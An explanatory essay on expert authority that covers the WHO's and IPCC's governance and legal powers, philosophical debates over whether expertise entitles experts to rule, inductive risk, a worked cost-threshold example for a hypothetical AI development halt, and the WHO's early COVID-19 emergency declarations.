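# Expert authority and public trust: the WHO in COVID-19, the IPCC, and who could order an AI halt

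## What the WHO and the IPCC can and cannot decide

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are international bodies through which experts inform governments about disease and the climate. Governments created both, pay for much of their work and choose their leaders. The doctors, epidemiologists and climate scientists who supply the knowledge are not elected. Governments decide whether to close a border or a coal plant, but they may do so partly because of these experts' conclusions, which can therefore affect billions of people.

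### The World Health Organization

The WHO is the United Nations' specialised agency for health. Its *Constitution*, which representatives of 61 states signed in 1946 and which came into force on 7 April 1948, calls it "the directing and coordinating authority on international health work", though it has less power than that phrase suggests. Delegates of the member states meet as the World Health Assembly, which sets policy and chooses the states that may each name a member of the Executive Board. According to Global Health Platform's *WHO DG Election*, the Board nominates a Director-General to run the organisation and the Assembly makes the appointment, next in May 2027. Governments propose the candidates. Health Policy Watch's *WHO DG Elections 2027* (2026) includes people proposed by Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Belgium. Samantaroy (2026), in *Selecting The Next WHO Director-General*, calls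 the job "a political office metaphorically clad in a white coat". The Director-General chooses the outside specialists who sit on an Emergency Committee and advise on particular outbreaks.

Member states pay the WHO fees based on their wealth and population, but the organization relies more on voluntary donations. After the United States, the biggest donor, announced its departure, the Assembly cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and raised fees by 20 percent, as eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reported. The increase should bring in another $90 million a year, which implies total fees of roughly $540 million a year, or about a quarter of the reduced budget. China now pays the largest fee, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*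 (2026). The WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of that year.

That last figure comes from *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, a guide by the American health policy research group KFF, which also counts 193 member states, excluding the United States. Exactly who belongs is less clear. *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*, from Think Global Health, says that only the United States has a right to leave, which it reserved when the WHO began, on condition that it had paid its dues for the year. The United States owes about $280 million. *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, from Health Policy Watch, reports that the remaining members have agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 if the debt is still unpaid, an odd step to take against a non-member. Argentina has also given notice. *World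 Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly declined to recognise that withdrawal and left the country's legal status open. Whatever its legal status, a state that stops paying and attending has in practice left, and the WHO has no means of bringing it back.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

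The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy. It does no research of its own; its authors review published research, as the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *About IPCC* explains. The "panel" consists of governments, 195 by the IPCC's own count, and their delegates decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report. They also elect the Bureau, currently 34 scientists who oversee the work and are not paid by the IPCC. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, who are volunteers, and the Bureau members responsible for each report choose among the nominees, considering expertise first but also region, gender and range of views. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* notes that scientists nominated by a government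 do not speak for it.

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but the Panel decides whether to prepare each one and sets its scope, schedule and budget under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*.

The IPCC is funded by its two parent organisations, the secretariat of the UN climate convention and voluntary contributions from member governments. The United States, the world's largest economy, has pulled back here too. On 7 January 2026 its government announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organisations. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the IPCC among them. For UN bodies, withdrawal means that US agencies stop taking part in them or funding them, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*.

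Governments also control the IPCC's budget, and in 2026 a dispute over it came close to stopping the panel's work. Countries had failed six times in nearly three years to agree on when the next three big reports should appear, and the dispute spread to the budget because some governments thought that particular spending plans favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already holds. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in early December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, described as a "severe compromise", and postponed the timetable decision again. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to join that online meeting, so a consensus of the IPCC's 195 members can in practice leave out countries without a working connection.

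### Advice and binding decisions

Nearly everything the WHO and the IPCC produce is advice. States are legally obliged to follow binding decisions, but not advice or recommendations, however good the science behind them.

The WHO's strongest instrument is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm that the Director-General can declare after hearing the Emergency Committee, even if the country with the outbreak objects. The International Health Regulations, the main body of international law on outbreaks, define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. Declaring one has some legal consequences. For instance, the WHO must normally keep an affected state's reports from general circulation among other governments, and a declaration lifts that restriction. Since September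 2025 the Regulations have also contained a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

The declaration does not oblige any government to act against the disease. It leads to temporary recommendations, in which the WHO may advise states to quarantine travellers, require vaccination or refuse entry to people from an affected area. Article 1 of the Regulations defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice", and each one lapses after three months unless the Director-General extends it. A government may ignore the advice or go further, but if its extra measures seriously disrupt international travel or trade, it has to give the WHO the health reasons and scientific evidence for them.

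The Regulations themselves are law, and they do place duties on states. Most of the firm ones concern information:

| Article | What a state must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Name a national authority to coordinate the work, and a contact point that the WHO can reach at all hours | None |
| 5 and 13 | Build and maintain the capacity to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats | Five years, with possible extensions |
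| 6 | Report every event on its territory that may amount to a PHEIC, and any health measures taken in response | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| 6 | Go on supplying details, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths | As the event continues |
| 9 | Report evidence of a health risk abroad that shows up in imported or exported cases, disease-carrying animals or goods | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
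| 10 | Answer when the WHO asks about an outbreak it has heard of from another source | 24 hours |
| 23 | Get travellers' informed consent before examining or vaccinating them, with limited exceptions | Before the procedure |

International law requires a government to report an outbreak promptly, but it generally doesn't require the government to follow the WHO's advice on containing it. The 24-hour deadline for reporting starts only once the state itself has assessed the event, so a slow or reluctant health ministry can delay it. The WHO can respond by using other sources and asking the state for confirmation. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is large enough, the WHO should pass on what it knows to other governments.

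The Regulations contain no penalties. When the Assembly last revised them, in 2024, the United States and the European Union wanted a stronger mechanism for checking compliance. The members settled for a committee of states that will help with implementation but cannot impose penalties.

Governments, not experts, made these rules law. They adopt regulations in the Assembly by vote or consensus, and the regulations then bind every member that does not object before a deadline. This is easier than an ordinary treaty, which binds only states that actively join, and it has helped bring 197 parties under the Regulations. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven, including Germany and Canada, said they first needed their parliaments' approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have refused for political reasons, mostly to do with sovereignty. As a result, a "pandemic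 emergency" now exists in law for most of the world, but not yet for those eleven countries.

The IPCC has no equivalent of the WHO's emergency declaration and no rules that states must obey. Its reports assess research on how the climate is changing, what the effects are and what various responses would achieve, but they don't recommend a policy. Governments approve each report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line, but they are agreeing only on its wording. The IPCC says their endorsement acknowledges that the report is a definitive assessment made under the agreed procedures. A government that approves a sentence about the harm from burning coal breaks no IPCC rule if it then licenses a coal mine. Any legal duties it has on climate come from treaties, such as the 2015 Paris Agreement, and from national law.

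The reports still matter to governments. States have spent three years fighting over the timetable because it determines whether the reports will be ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress towards its goals. They would be unlikely to fight for that long if they expected the reports to have no effect.

### Authority, legitimacy, trust and delegation

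People who argue about whether to "listen to the experts" often run together several things that can come apart.

A source has epistemic authority on a subject if others have good reason to believe it on that subject. A harbour engineer who cannot check a model of the Antarctic ice sheet has good reason to accept the IPCC's range for sea-level rise, because specialists wrote it and hundreds of reviewers commented on the drafts. Practical authority is a right to decide what others must do. A port health officer who can lawfully order a ship's passengers into quarantine has practical authority. Even a passenger who is a better epidemiologist than the officer, and is right that the quarantine is pointless, must stay aboard.

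The WHO and the IPCC have a good deal of epistemic authority but very little practical authority. However much a body knows, its knowledge does not give it the right to command, as the example of the passenger on the ship shows. A passenger who knows better gives the officer a reason to reconsider, and the officer might be foolish not to listen, but knowing better does not give the passenger the power to release everyone on board.

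Legitimacy is the right to make decisions for others, whether or not people believe one has it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, which surveys can measure, that a body has this right and uses it properly. If 80 percent of a country's people told pollsters that the WHO may order their borders shut, its perceived legitimacy there would be very high. It would still have no right to do so, because nobody has given it that right and the Regulations leave the choice to governments. Conversely, a parliament may have every right to pass a vaccination law even when half the public believes it doesn't.

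Trust is people's reliance on a body, and trustworthiness is whether the body deserves it. A mayor who plans a sea wall around an IPCC projection without reading the chapter behind it is trusting the IPCC. Whether the IPCC deserves that trust depends on how the authors handled the evidence, and on safeguards such as the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy and its procedure for dealing with errors. Most people have never heard of either safeguard, so a survey of public trust in climate scientists is little evidence by itself of how well the safeguards work.

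States delegate when they grant a body limited power to make decisions, usually by treaty. Delegation is one way a body with epistemic authority could also gain some practical authority. The Director-General's power to declare a PHEIC is a small example. States defined what counts as an emergency and required the Director-General to consider the Emergency Committee's advice, but they kept the power to decide how to respond to a declaration.

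An AI halt, meaning an enforced stop or ceiling on the development of more capable AI systems, would require the power to turn an expert finding into an obligation, which governments have withheld from the WHO and the IPCC. If a panel of leading AI researchers correctly concluded that the next generation of systems would escape human control, governments and companies would have excellent reason to believe it. But the finding alone would not oblige any company to shut down its computers, or any state to make it do so. For the experts to have the last word, their finding would have to bind even states that dislike it, and those states can stop paying and leave, as the WHO and the IPCC have both experienced.

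## Arguments for and against letting experts decide

The simplest argument for giving experts the power to bind governments has three steps:

1. Experts judge certain dangers better than other people do.
2. Other people therefore do better by following the experts than by relying on their own judgement.
3. Experts may therefore make decisions that bind other people.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) criticizes a closely related argument for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The argument rests on three claims: political decisions can be better or worse, a few people know more than others about which are better, and that knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

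The modest claim that experts judge some dangers better than other people is hard to deny. It requires them to know more than others, not to know everything. It is also compatible with equal respect for all because, as Estlund points out, people who deserve equal respect can still differ in how well they judge. But the claim is weaker for broader subjects. A virologist who knows better than anyone how a virus spreads may have no special knowledge of how a year without school affects a seven-year-old.

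Experts' knowledge does not guarantee that people would do better by following them. An expert can judge a danger well and still give self-serving orders. People may pick the wrong expert, or resist an order so fiercely that it does more harm than good. Anyone arguing for expert control therefore has to show that obeying a given body on a given kind of decision would lead to better results. Even then, it would take a further argument to show that people are obliged to obey.

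### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version of that further argument. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma 2007) divides this conception into three theses, which the example of an avalanche forecaster can illustrate.

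Suppose a forecaster can close the only road out of a mountain village. The villagers want to stay alive, and they want to get to work. Under the dependence thesis, the forecaster should decide based on those reasons, not on private interests such as a relative's hotel business. Under the normal justification thesis, the forecaster has authority over the villagers to the extent that they would act on those reasons better by obeying the closures than by judging the snow for themselves. Under the pre-emption thesis, a closure replaces a villager's own judgement about whether to drive, rather than being weighed against other evidence such as a clear sky.

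Simple arithmetic supports pre-emption, which sounds like the oddest of these ideas. Suppose the forecaster is right about the road on 90 percent of days and a villager on 70 percent. If the villager obeys only when the two agree, the villager is always following their own judgment and is still right on only 70 percent of days. To be right on 90 percent of days, the villager has to obey even when the closure looks silly.

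This theory would give international bodies considerable authority, but more over some countries than others. A health ministry with three epidemiologists might do much better by obeying a world panel on outbreaks, so the panel would have practical authority over it. A country with a large disease agency of its own might do no better by obeying, and the panel would then have no authority over it, at least on this ground. Raz accepted such results. In one of his examples, an expert pharmacologist may not have to obey the government on drug safety, even though other citizens do.

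That is a problem for anyone who wants a body to bind the whole world, and especially for an AI halt, since the best-informed laboratories would have the strongest claim to be exempt. Coordination partly solves it. Suppose five companies each have reason to stop, but each will do so only if the other four do. A common order could help all five, including the one with the best scientists, act on a reason they already have. This works only if the companies expect one another to obey. On Raz's theory, then, a body may need power over behaviour before it can acquire the right to use it, and international scientific bodies have very little of that power.

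Doing better by obeying is only one of the conditions that *The Service Conception* lists. Raz also required that getting the right answer be more important than deciding for oneself. For example, even a matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority to choose someone's spouse. People will disagree about whether a nation's economic future is more like an avalanche, where the right answer matters more, or a marriage, where deciding for oneself does.

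In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz's whole approach, arguing that the benefits of obeying someone are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that the person has authority. A man might save far more for his old age if he treated his thrifty sister's advice as law. He would be wise to do so, but she would still have no standing to demand it or to punish him for overspending. If Darwall is right, governments would have an excellent reason to adopt a policy of following a panel that had predicted disasters perfectly, but someone would still have to grant the panel the right to give orders.

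Scott Hershovitz raises a related difficulty in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012) similarly argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound decisions cannot fully explain democratic authority. If a parliament passed a tax law slightly worse than the one a committee of economists would have written, most people would still consider themselves bound by the parliament's law rather than the committee's draft, because of how the parliament was chosen.

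It can also be hard to know who passes Raz's test. Raz held that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises his theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Daniel Viehoff uses a similar worry to argue against rule by experts in *Authority and Expertise*. He holds that the only plausible case for an expert's authority is that it makes up for the subject's own unreliability. But if choosing whom to obey takes the same skill that the subject lacks, that choice will be unreliable too. For example, a villager who cannot read snow may also be unable to tell a good forecaster from a confident fraud.

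### Estlund and the expert/boss fallacy

Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people may rule because they would rule better. He replies to would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Most patients do what the doctor tells them, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent, so medicine is not the counterexample it can appear to be. A surgeon who forced a stranger to have a diseased appendix removed would lack that consent, even if the diagnosis was correct.

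Estlund bases the slogan on a general requirement. He argues that to have coercive power over others, a person or a state needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. If everyone had to accept the justification, a single fanatic could veto any government, so Estlund excludes some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others. But a view does not have to be true to qualify. Even if the pope did know God's will, it would be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because their disbelief would not be the kind of mistake that disqualifies a view.

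Expertise fails this requirement because people can reasonably dispute who has it. Under Estlund's rule of "no invidious comparisons", no claim that certain citizens are politically wiser than the rest will be acceptable to all qualified points of view. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this rule to the proposal that economists or university graduates should get extra votes, arguing that a citizen could reasonably suspect that these voters' education came with biases that cancel out its benefits. Estlund needed to show only that the suspicion was reasonable, not that it was correct.

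The same argument clearly counts against a world panel. If most of its members trained in a few rich countries, a minister from a poor country might reasonably doubt that they would properly weigh the harm a halt would do to her country, even if she trusted their science.

Estlund argues that expert rule needs more justification than democracy, even though people can reasonably object to both. People who lose one majority vote may win the next, whereas unequal votes formally and permanently place some people under others. In his view, that additional subordination should not exist unless someone can justify it. This argument fits a single country better than the world. International bodies usually give each state one vote, so a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about ten thousand people, has vastly more weight than a citizen of India. Moving power from experts to an assembly of states would therefore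 not give people an equal vote.

Other critics think Estlund has not drawn the boundary between qualified and unqualified views in a principled way. He deliberately leaves much of it open in *Democratic Authority* and fills in particular cases as his argument requires. In international politics, much of the dispute is about where that boundary lies. If a government calls a panel a tool of a rival power, there is no agreed judge of whether the government is raising a reasonable doubt or merely protecting its own industry.

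The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the informed. His *The Right to a Competent Electorate* concedes that epistocracy, too, fails the acceptability requirement, but argues that it is less unjust than universal suffrage because people have a right to have any power over them used competently. Bryan Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's answer to the charge of fallacy. Brennan claims that incompetence is enough to take power away from someone, much as a defendant can object to jurors who slept through the trial. He does not claim that expertise is enough to give someone power.

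This argument supports only part of the case for expert rule. A town may be able to show that a company is too careless to run a chemical plant without showing which inspector has the right to close it. The argument still exposes a weakness in treating the absence of authority as the default. If no one may stop a dangerous activity until all reasonable people agree on who should stop it, those carrying it on keep imposing the risk without having been asked for a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Estlund's requirement is therefore a stronger objection to putting experts in charge in general than to stopping those who endanger others.

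### Delegation, results and the division of labour

Knowledge alone does not give anyone the right to decide, so supporters of expert power usually add another justification. The most familiar is delegation. A body can get its right to decide from the consent of states, as a surgeon gets the right to operate from the consent of the patient, without anyone having to accept that its members are the wisest people available.

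Governments give the consent, but whole populations live with the result. When a government that jails its opponents ratifies a treaty, its people can hardly be said to have agreed to it. In democracies, too, voters are far removed from the experts. They choose a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate, who helps to choose the head of an organisation, who picks the experts. Few voters could name any of those experts. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that does not object can be counted as consenting.

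Such consent still has some value. The Soviet government signed the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere without asking its people, and hardly anyone thinks the ban lacked force for that reason. If a dictator's signature counted for nothing, treaties could not protect the dictator's subjects either. A sensible response is to ask for better consent as the power grows. A government's signature may be enough for a duty to report outbreaks. A power to close down an industry could reasonably require votes in parliaments, a narrow mandate, an expiry date and some way to appeal. But however good the consent of its members, a treaty does not bind states that never join it, and a halt might matter most in those states.

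Good results are another possible ground for authority, and they clearly matter. Estlund observes that if fairness were the whole point of democracy, tossing a coin would do just as well as holding an election and would be much cheaper. People want their views to matter partly because they expect the outcome to be better than chance.

Yet the historical record does not favour expert rule. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, surveys evidence that democracies protect basic rights better than other systems, provide more public goods, avoid famines and tend not to fight one another. They have also done much better than any government that described itself as rule by the wise. Groups that gain the vote tend to gain in other ways. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black Southerners and poor whites in the United States lost school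 funding and other state resources after Black people lost the vote, and recovered much of what they had lost fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

This evidence compares whole systems of government, so it applies less to a body with power over one technical question. Many successful democracies let a central bank set interest rates. But a central bank makes decisions every few weeks, and people can see what happens to prices. A body meant to prevent a single catastrophe has no such record. If it orders a stop and nothing terrible happens, supporters will say the stop worked and critics will say there was never any danger.

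Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. He divides it this way because people broadly recognise experts on means, such as engineers and economists, but not on aims. Some people surely think better than others about what a society should pursue, but in a society with many different values there is no uncontroversial way to identify them.

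A critical post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) says that under this model people would vote on values but not on policies, so they would not choose between free trade and protectionism. Christiano also sees a gap in the model, because people who set the aims without knowing whether anyone is pursuing them have very incomplete control. To find out, they need some of the factual knowledge that the model was supposed to let them do without.

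The aims must also be definite enough to guide policy. An instruction to "avoid catastrophe at a reasonable cost" would leave a panel of experts to decide almost everything important, whereas "stop if the chance of catastrophe this year exceeds 2 percent" would give them a factual question to answer. No global electorate exists to choose between such instructions, so governments would have to choose, which brings back the doubts about their consent.

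### Inductive risk

The division of labour works only if experts can do their part without bringing in their own aims. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that this is harder than it looks. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) quotes at length Richard Rudner's classic argument of 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends, in Rudner's words, on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake".

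Deciding how much evidence to require before acting is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how serious a mistake would be. If sample tests show that a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates are equally likely to be good, a factory might reasonably ship the bearings but hold back the vaccine, because a bad vaccine can paralyse a child. The risk of acting on a wrong scientific conclusion is called inductive risk. The WHO faced it when deciding how much evidence to demand before recommending masks.

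Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to those who must act. A batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and a doctor and a vet could sensibly want different levels of safety. A scientist who declares the batch "safe" will fail one of them. If the scientist instead says that it is 99.9 percent likely to be free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each weigh that figure against what is at stake.

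Jeffrey illustrates the weighing with a frozen lake. Someone thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and considers an afternoon's skating as good as a soaking is bad. Multiplying each outcome's value by its relative likelihood gives 4 for skating and −1 for falling in. The total of 3 beats the 0 from staying on the bank, so the person should skate. Someone who agreed about the ice but hated cold water five times as much as they loved skating would get 4 − 5 = −1 and stay off.

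Rudner had already argued that saying the probability is 80 percent means accepting the hypothesis that 80 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey responded that scientists need not "accept" that hypothesis either, but counted the objection among the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his approach needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it does not look much like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

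Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the subject around 2000, argued that value judgements enter long before scientists announce a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Douglas's main case was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. The probability of harm reported to regulators already reflects how the pathologist classified the doubtful growths. Counting them as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as benign makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one.

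Gregor Betz defends a version of Jeffrey's position. His paper *In defence of the value free ideal* argues that scientists can avoid such value judgements by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully, and gives the IPCC as an example of how to do this. For instance, a researcher faced with two disputed classifications can report what follows from each instead of choosing between them. A wide range or a conditional statement leaves less room for a hidden preference than a single confident number.

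Careful wording also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose which uncertainties to mention, since a report that included every conceivable one would be useless. A minister deciding whether to close a plant still has to turn a range into a yes or a no, often by asking the scientists what they would do. Jeffrey and Betz are still right about the most important part. Experts cannot remove every value judgement from their work, but they can leave the biggest one, how much risk is too much, to others. Some treaties establish this division in advance by making scientists responsible for the findings and states for the response.

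It would be a mistake to base a body's right to decide on the claim that its science is value-free. Hicks, in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), argues that the ideal of value-free science defeats itself when used to justify authority in this way. There is nearly always a respectable case for another method or more data, so a company or government with enough money can find a credentialed expert to make it. A dispute about whose interests should come first then turns into an endless dispute about methods. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers should state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. Philosophers are still divided, although Stamenkovic (2024) finds that the field has clearly moved towards giving values a larger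 role in science.

### When an emergency stop is worth its cost

An invented example shows how much can depend on the judgement that Jeffrey would leave to others. Suppose a panel is considering an emergency stop to the development of more capable AI systems. Let p be the chance of a disaster if development continues, L the loss that a stop would avoid, and C the cost of stopping. Without a stop, the expected loss is p × L. If a stop is certain to prevent the disaster, it is worth its cost when

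p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Stopping therefore makes sense when the chance of disaster, p, is above the threshold C / L. Two experts on the panel have studied the same evidence and agree that p is 4 percent and L is 5,000, in whatever unit they use for harm. They also accept the same forecast of what a stop would do, including how many years it would delay new medicines. But one of them gives much more weight to the patients who would go without those medicines, and so puts C, the harm from stopping, at 400 instead of 100.

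| | Chance of disaster (p) | Expected loss without a stop (p × L) | Cost of stopping (C) | Threshold (C / L) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4% | 200 | 100 | 2% | Stop |
| Second expert | 4% | 200 | 400 | 8% | Continue |

The two experts agree about AI but disagree about how much a delayed medicine matters, so more research on AI would not settle their disagreement. Their scientific training does not make either of them better at deciding that question. If the panel voted, its members' moral views would decide the outcome, though the public might well believe that the decision was based on science.

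Values also influence whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. Suppose the panel can only narrow p, the chance of disaster, to between 1 and 5 percent. Further research could change the answer for the first expert, whose threshold is 2 percent, but not for the second, because the whole range is below that expert's threshold of 8 percent.

The decision rule can also be disputed. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst possible outcome would compare a loss of 5,000 with one of 100 or 400 and stop in either case, even if p were one in a million. Jeffrey calls this rule, known as minimax, "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but accepts that maximum caution may sometimes be right and admits being unable to say when.

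Governments could take the moral question away from the panel by setting the threshold for a halt in advance. The same method would work for lifting a halt, with new estimates of the danger and of the losses from keeping it in place. But the experts' views on a halt could still influence their estimates. If the threshold were 2 percent, a panel hesitating between 1.9 and 2.1 would know which figure would trigger a halt, and a member who badly wanted one would have a reason to round up.

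### How lay people can judge experts

All of this assumes that governments and citizens can tell which experts to believe. Most of them cannot check the experts' work, and Christiano reports that in American surveys between 30 and 60 percent of people get basic questions about politics wrong. But people do about as badly when asked what is in their food or how their machines work, and they still manage to use both. They rely on cues from others who know more, and do well when those cues are reliable. Eric Beerbohm's chapter *The Division of Democratic Labor* likewise describes how citizens can depend on credentialed experts for the facts behind their own judgements about justice.

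Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who studied how people gain knowledge from one another, listed in 2001 five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

- how well each side argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what qualified outsiders think of them, as shown by degrees, posts and prizes
- whether they have interests or biases that might distort their views
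- how often they have been right before

Each way of judging experts has weaknesses. A fluent speaker may win a debate while being wrong. The number of experts who agree means little if they are all repeating one source, so a guru and a thousand obedient followers count as one opinion. Goldman thought track records especially useful, because a layperson can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, people can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, even though few of them could calculate the date.

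The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that an ordinary person with an internet connection can do much of this checking. In her method, the person first ranks people by expertise, from those with no relevant training up to the leading researchers, and then looks for signs of dishonesty or irresponsibility, such as undisclosed funding, misquoting opponents, avoiding peer review or continuing to repeat refuted claims. Finally, the person checks whether the trustworthy experts agree. The method gives a clear answer on climate change because the leading researchers overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet.

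These methods partly answer Viehoff. Spotting a conflict of interest takes a different skill from estimating the danger of a virus or an AI system, so people who are bad at estimating the danger may still be decent judges of who should estimate it. The methods work less well for a disaster that has never happened. No one has a track record of predicting it, the leading researchers may disagree about its probability by a factor of a hundred, and many of those who know the technology best may work for the companies that a halt would close. A government could then follow all of Goldman's and Anderson's advice and still not know whom to believe.

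## How the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency

The WHO has a track record that outsiders can check. Critics most often cite January 2020, when the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had to decide whether a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China, was a global emergency.

### The procedure for declaring an emergency

The rules in force at the time were those of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005). An outbreak goes through these steps on its way to a global alarm:

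1. The state with the outbreak assesses it using a checklist in Annex 2. The checklist asks whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether other countries may restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO (Article 6).
2. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it must ask the state for confirmation before acting on the report (Articles 9 and 10).
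3. A Director-General who thinks that a PHEIC is under way consults the state. If they agree, the Emergency Committee advises on which temporary recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency at all (Article 12).
4. The Director-General picks the committee from a roster of experts. At least one member should be someone whom the affected state nominated, and that state may present its case (Articles 48 and 49).
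5. The Director-General makes the final decision (Articles 12 and 49).
6. If there is an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations (Article 15). These should restrict travel and trade no more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well (Article 17).

The Director-General must consider the committee's advice but does not have to follow it. The decision must also take into account the information provided by the state, the checklist, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic. In July 2022, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had split nine to six against it.

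The standard of proof for declaring an emergency is low, and the Director-General need not wait for certainty. Article 1 defines a public health risk as a "likelihood" of an event that may harm people's health, and the event need only "potentially" require a coordinated response. But the rules give the WHO no way to get evidence from an unwilling government. A state can refuse the WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak on site, and no article gives WHO staff a right to enter.

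### January to March 2020

On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia cases with no known cause. The WHO asked the Chinese government for confirmation on 1 January and got a reply two days later, although Article 10 of the International Health Regulations allows 24 hours. On 14 January, the WHO told the public that Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of spread between people. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

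The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. According to the WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), China had confirmed 557 cases by the second day, and officials from Japan, Thailand and South Korea also reported on the situation in their countries. The members "expressed divergent views" on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). On the first day they advised that it was not, but that they should meet again within days. They were still divided on the second day, and the chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that the split was about even.

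Tedros sided with the cautious half of the committee. He called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one, as Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported. The Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on the same day. Some committee members had disliked having to choose between declaring a global emergency and declaring nothing, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

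The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) records that the committee met for five hours on 30 January and this time agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC. Tedros declared one that evening. The WHO then knew of 83 cases in 18 countries outside China, with human-to-human spread in three of them. The committee advised against any restriction on travel or trade.

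The emergency declaration was the only formal alarm the WHO could give. On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros said that COVID-19 could be "characterized as a pandemic". The word had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time, and he added that it did not change what countries should do. Many people still think the WHO raised the alarm on 11 March, six weeks later than it did, partly because many governments took their first strict measures around that date.

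### How states treated the advice on travel

Governments disregarded the advice on travel almost at once. The United States announced on 31 January that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China, and Australia did much the same a day later. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, which include refusing entry or delaying travellers for more than 24 hours. The true number was probably higher, since the count relied on governments to report their own measures. By late April, the UN's tourism agency had found restrictions at every destination it tracked.

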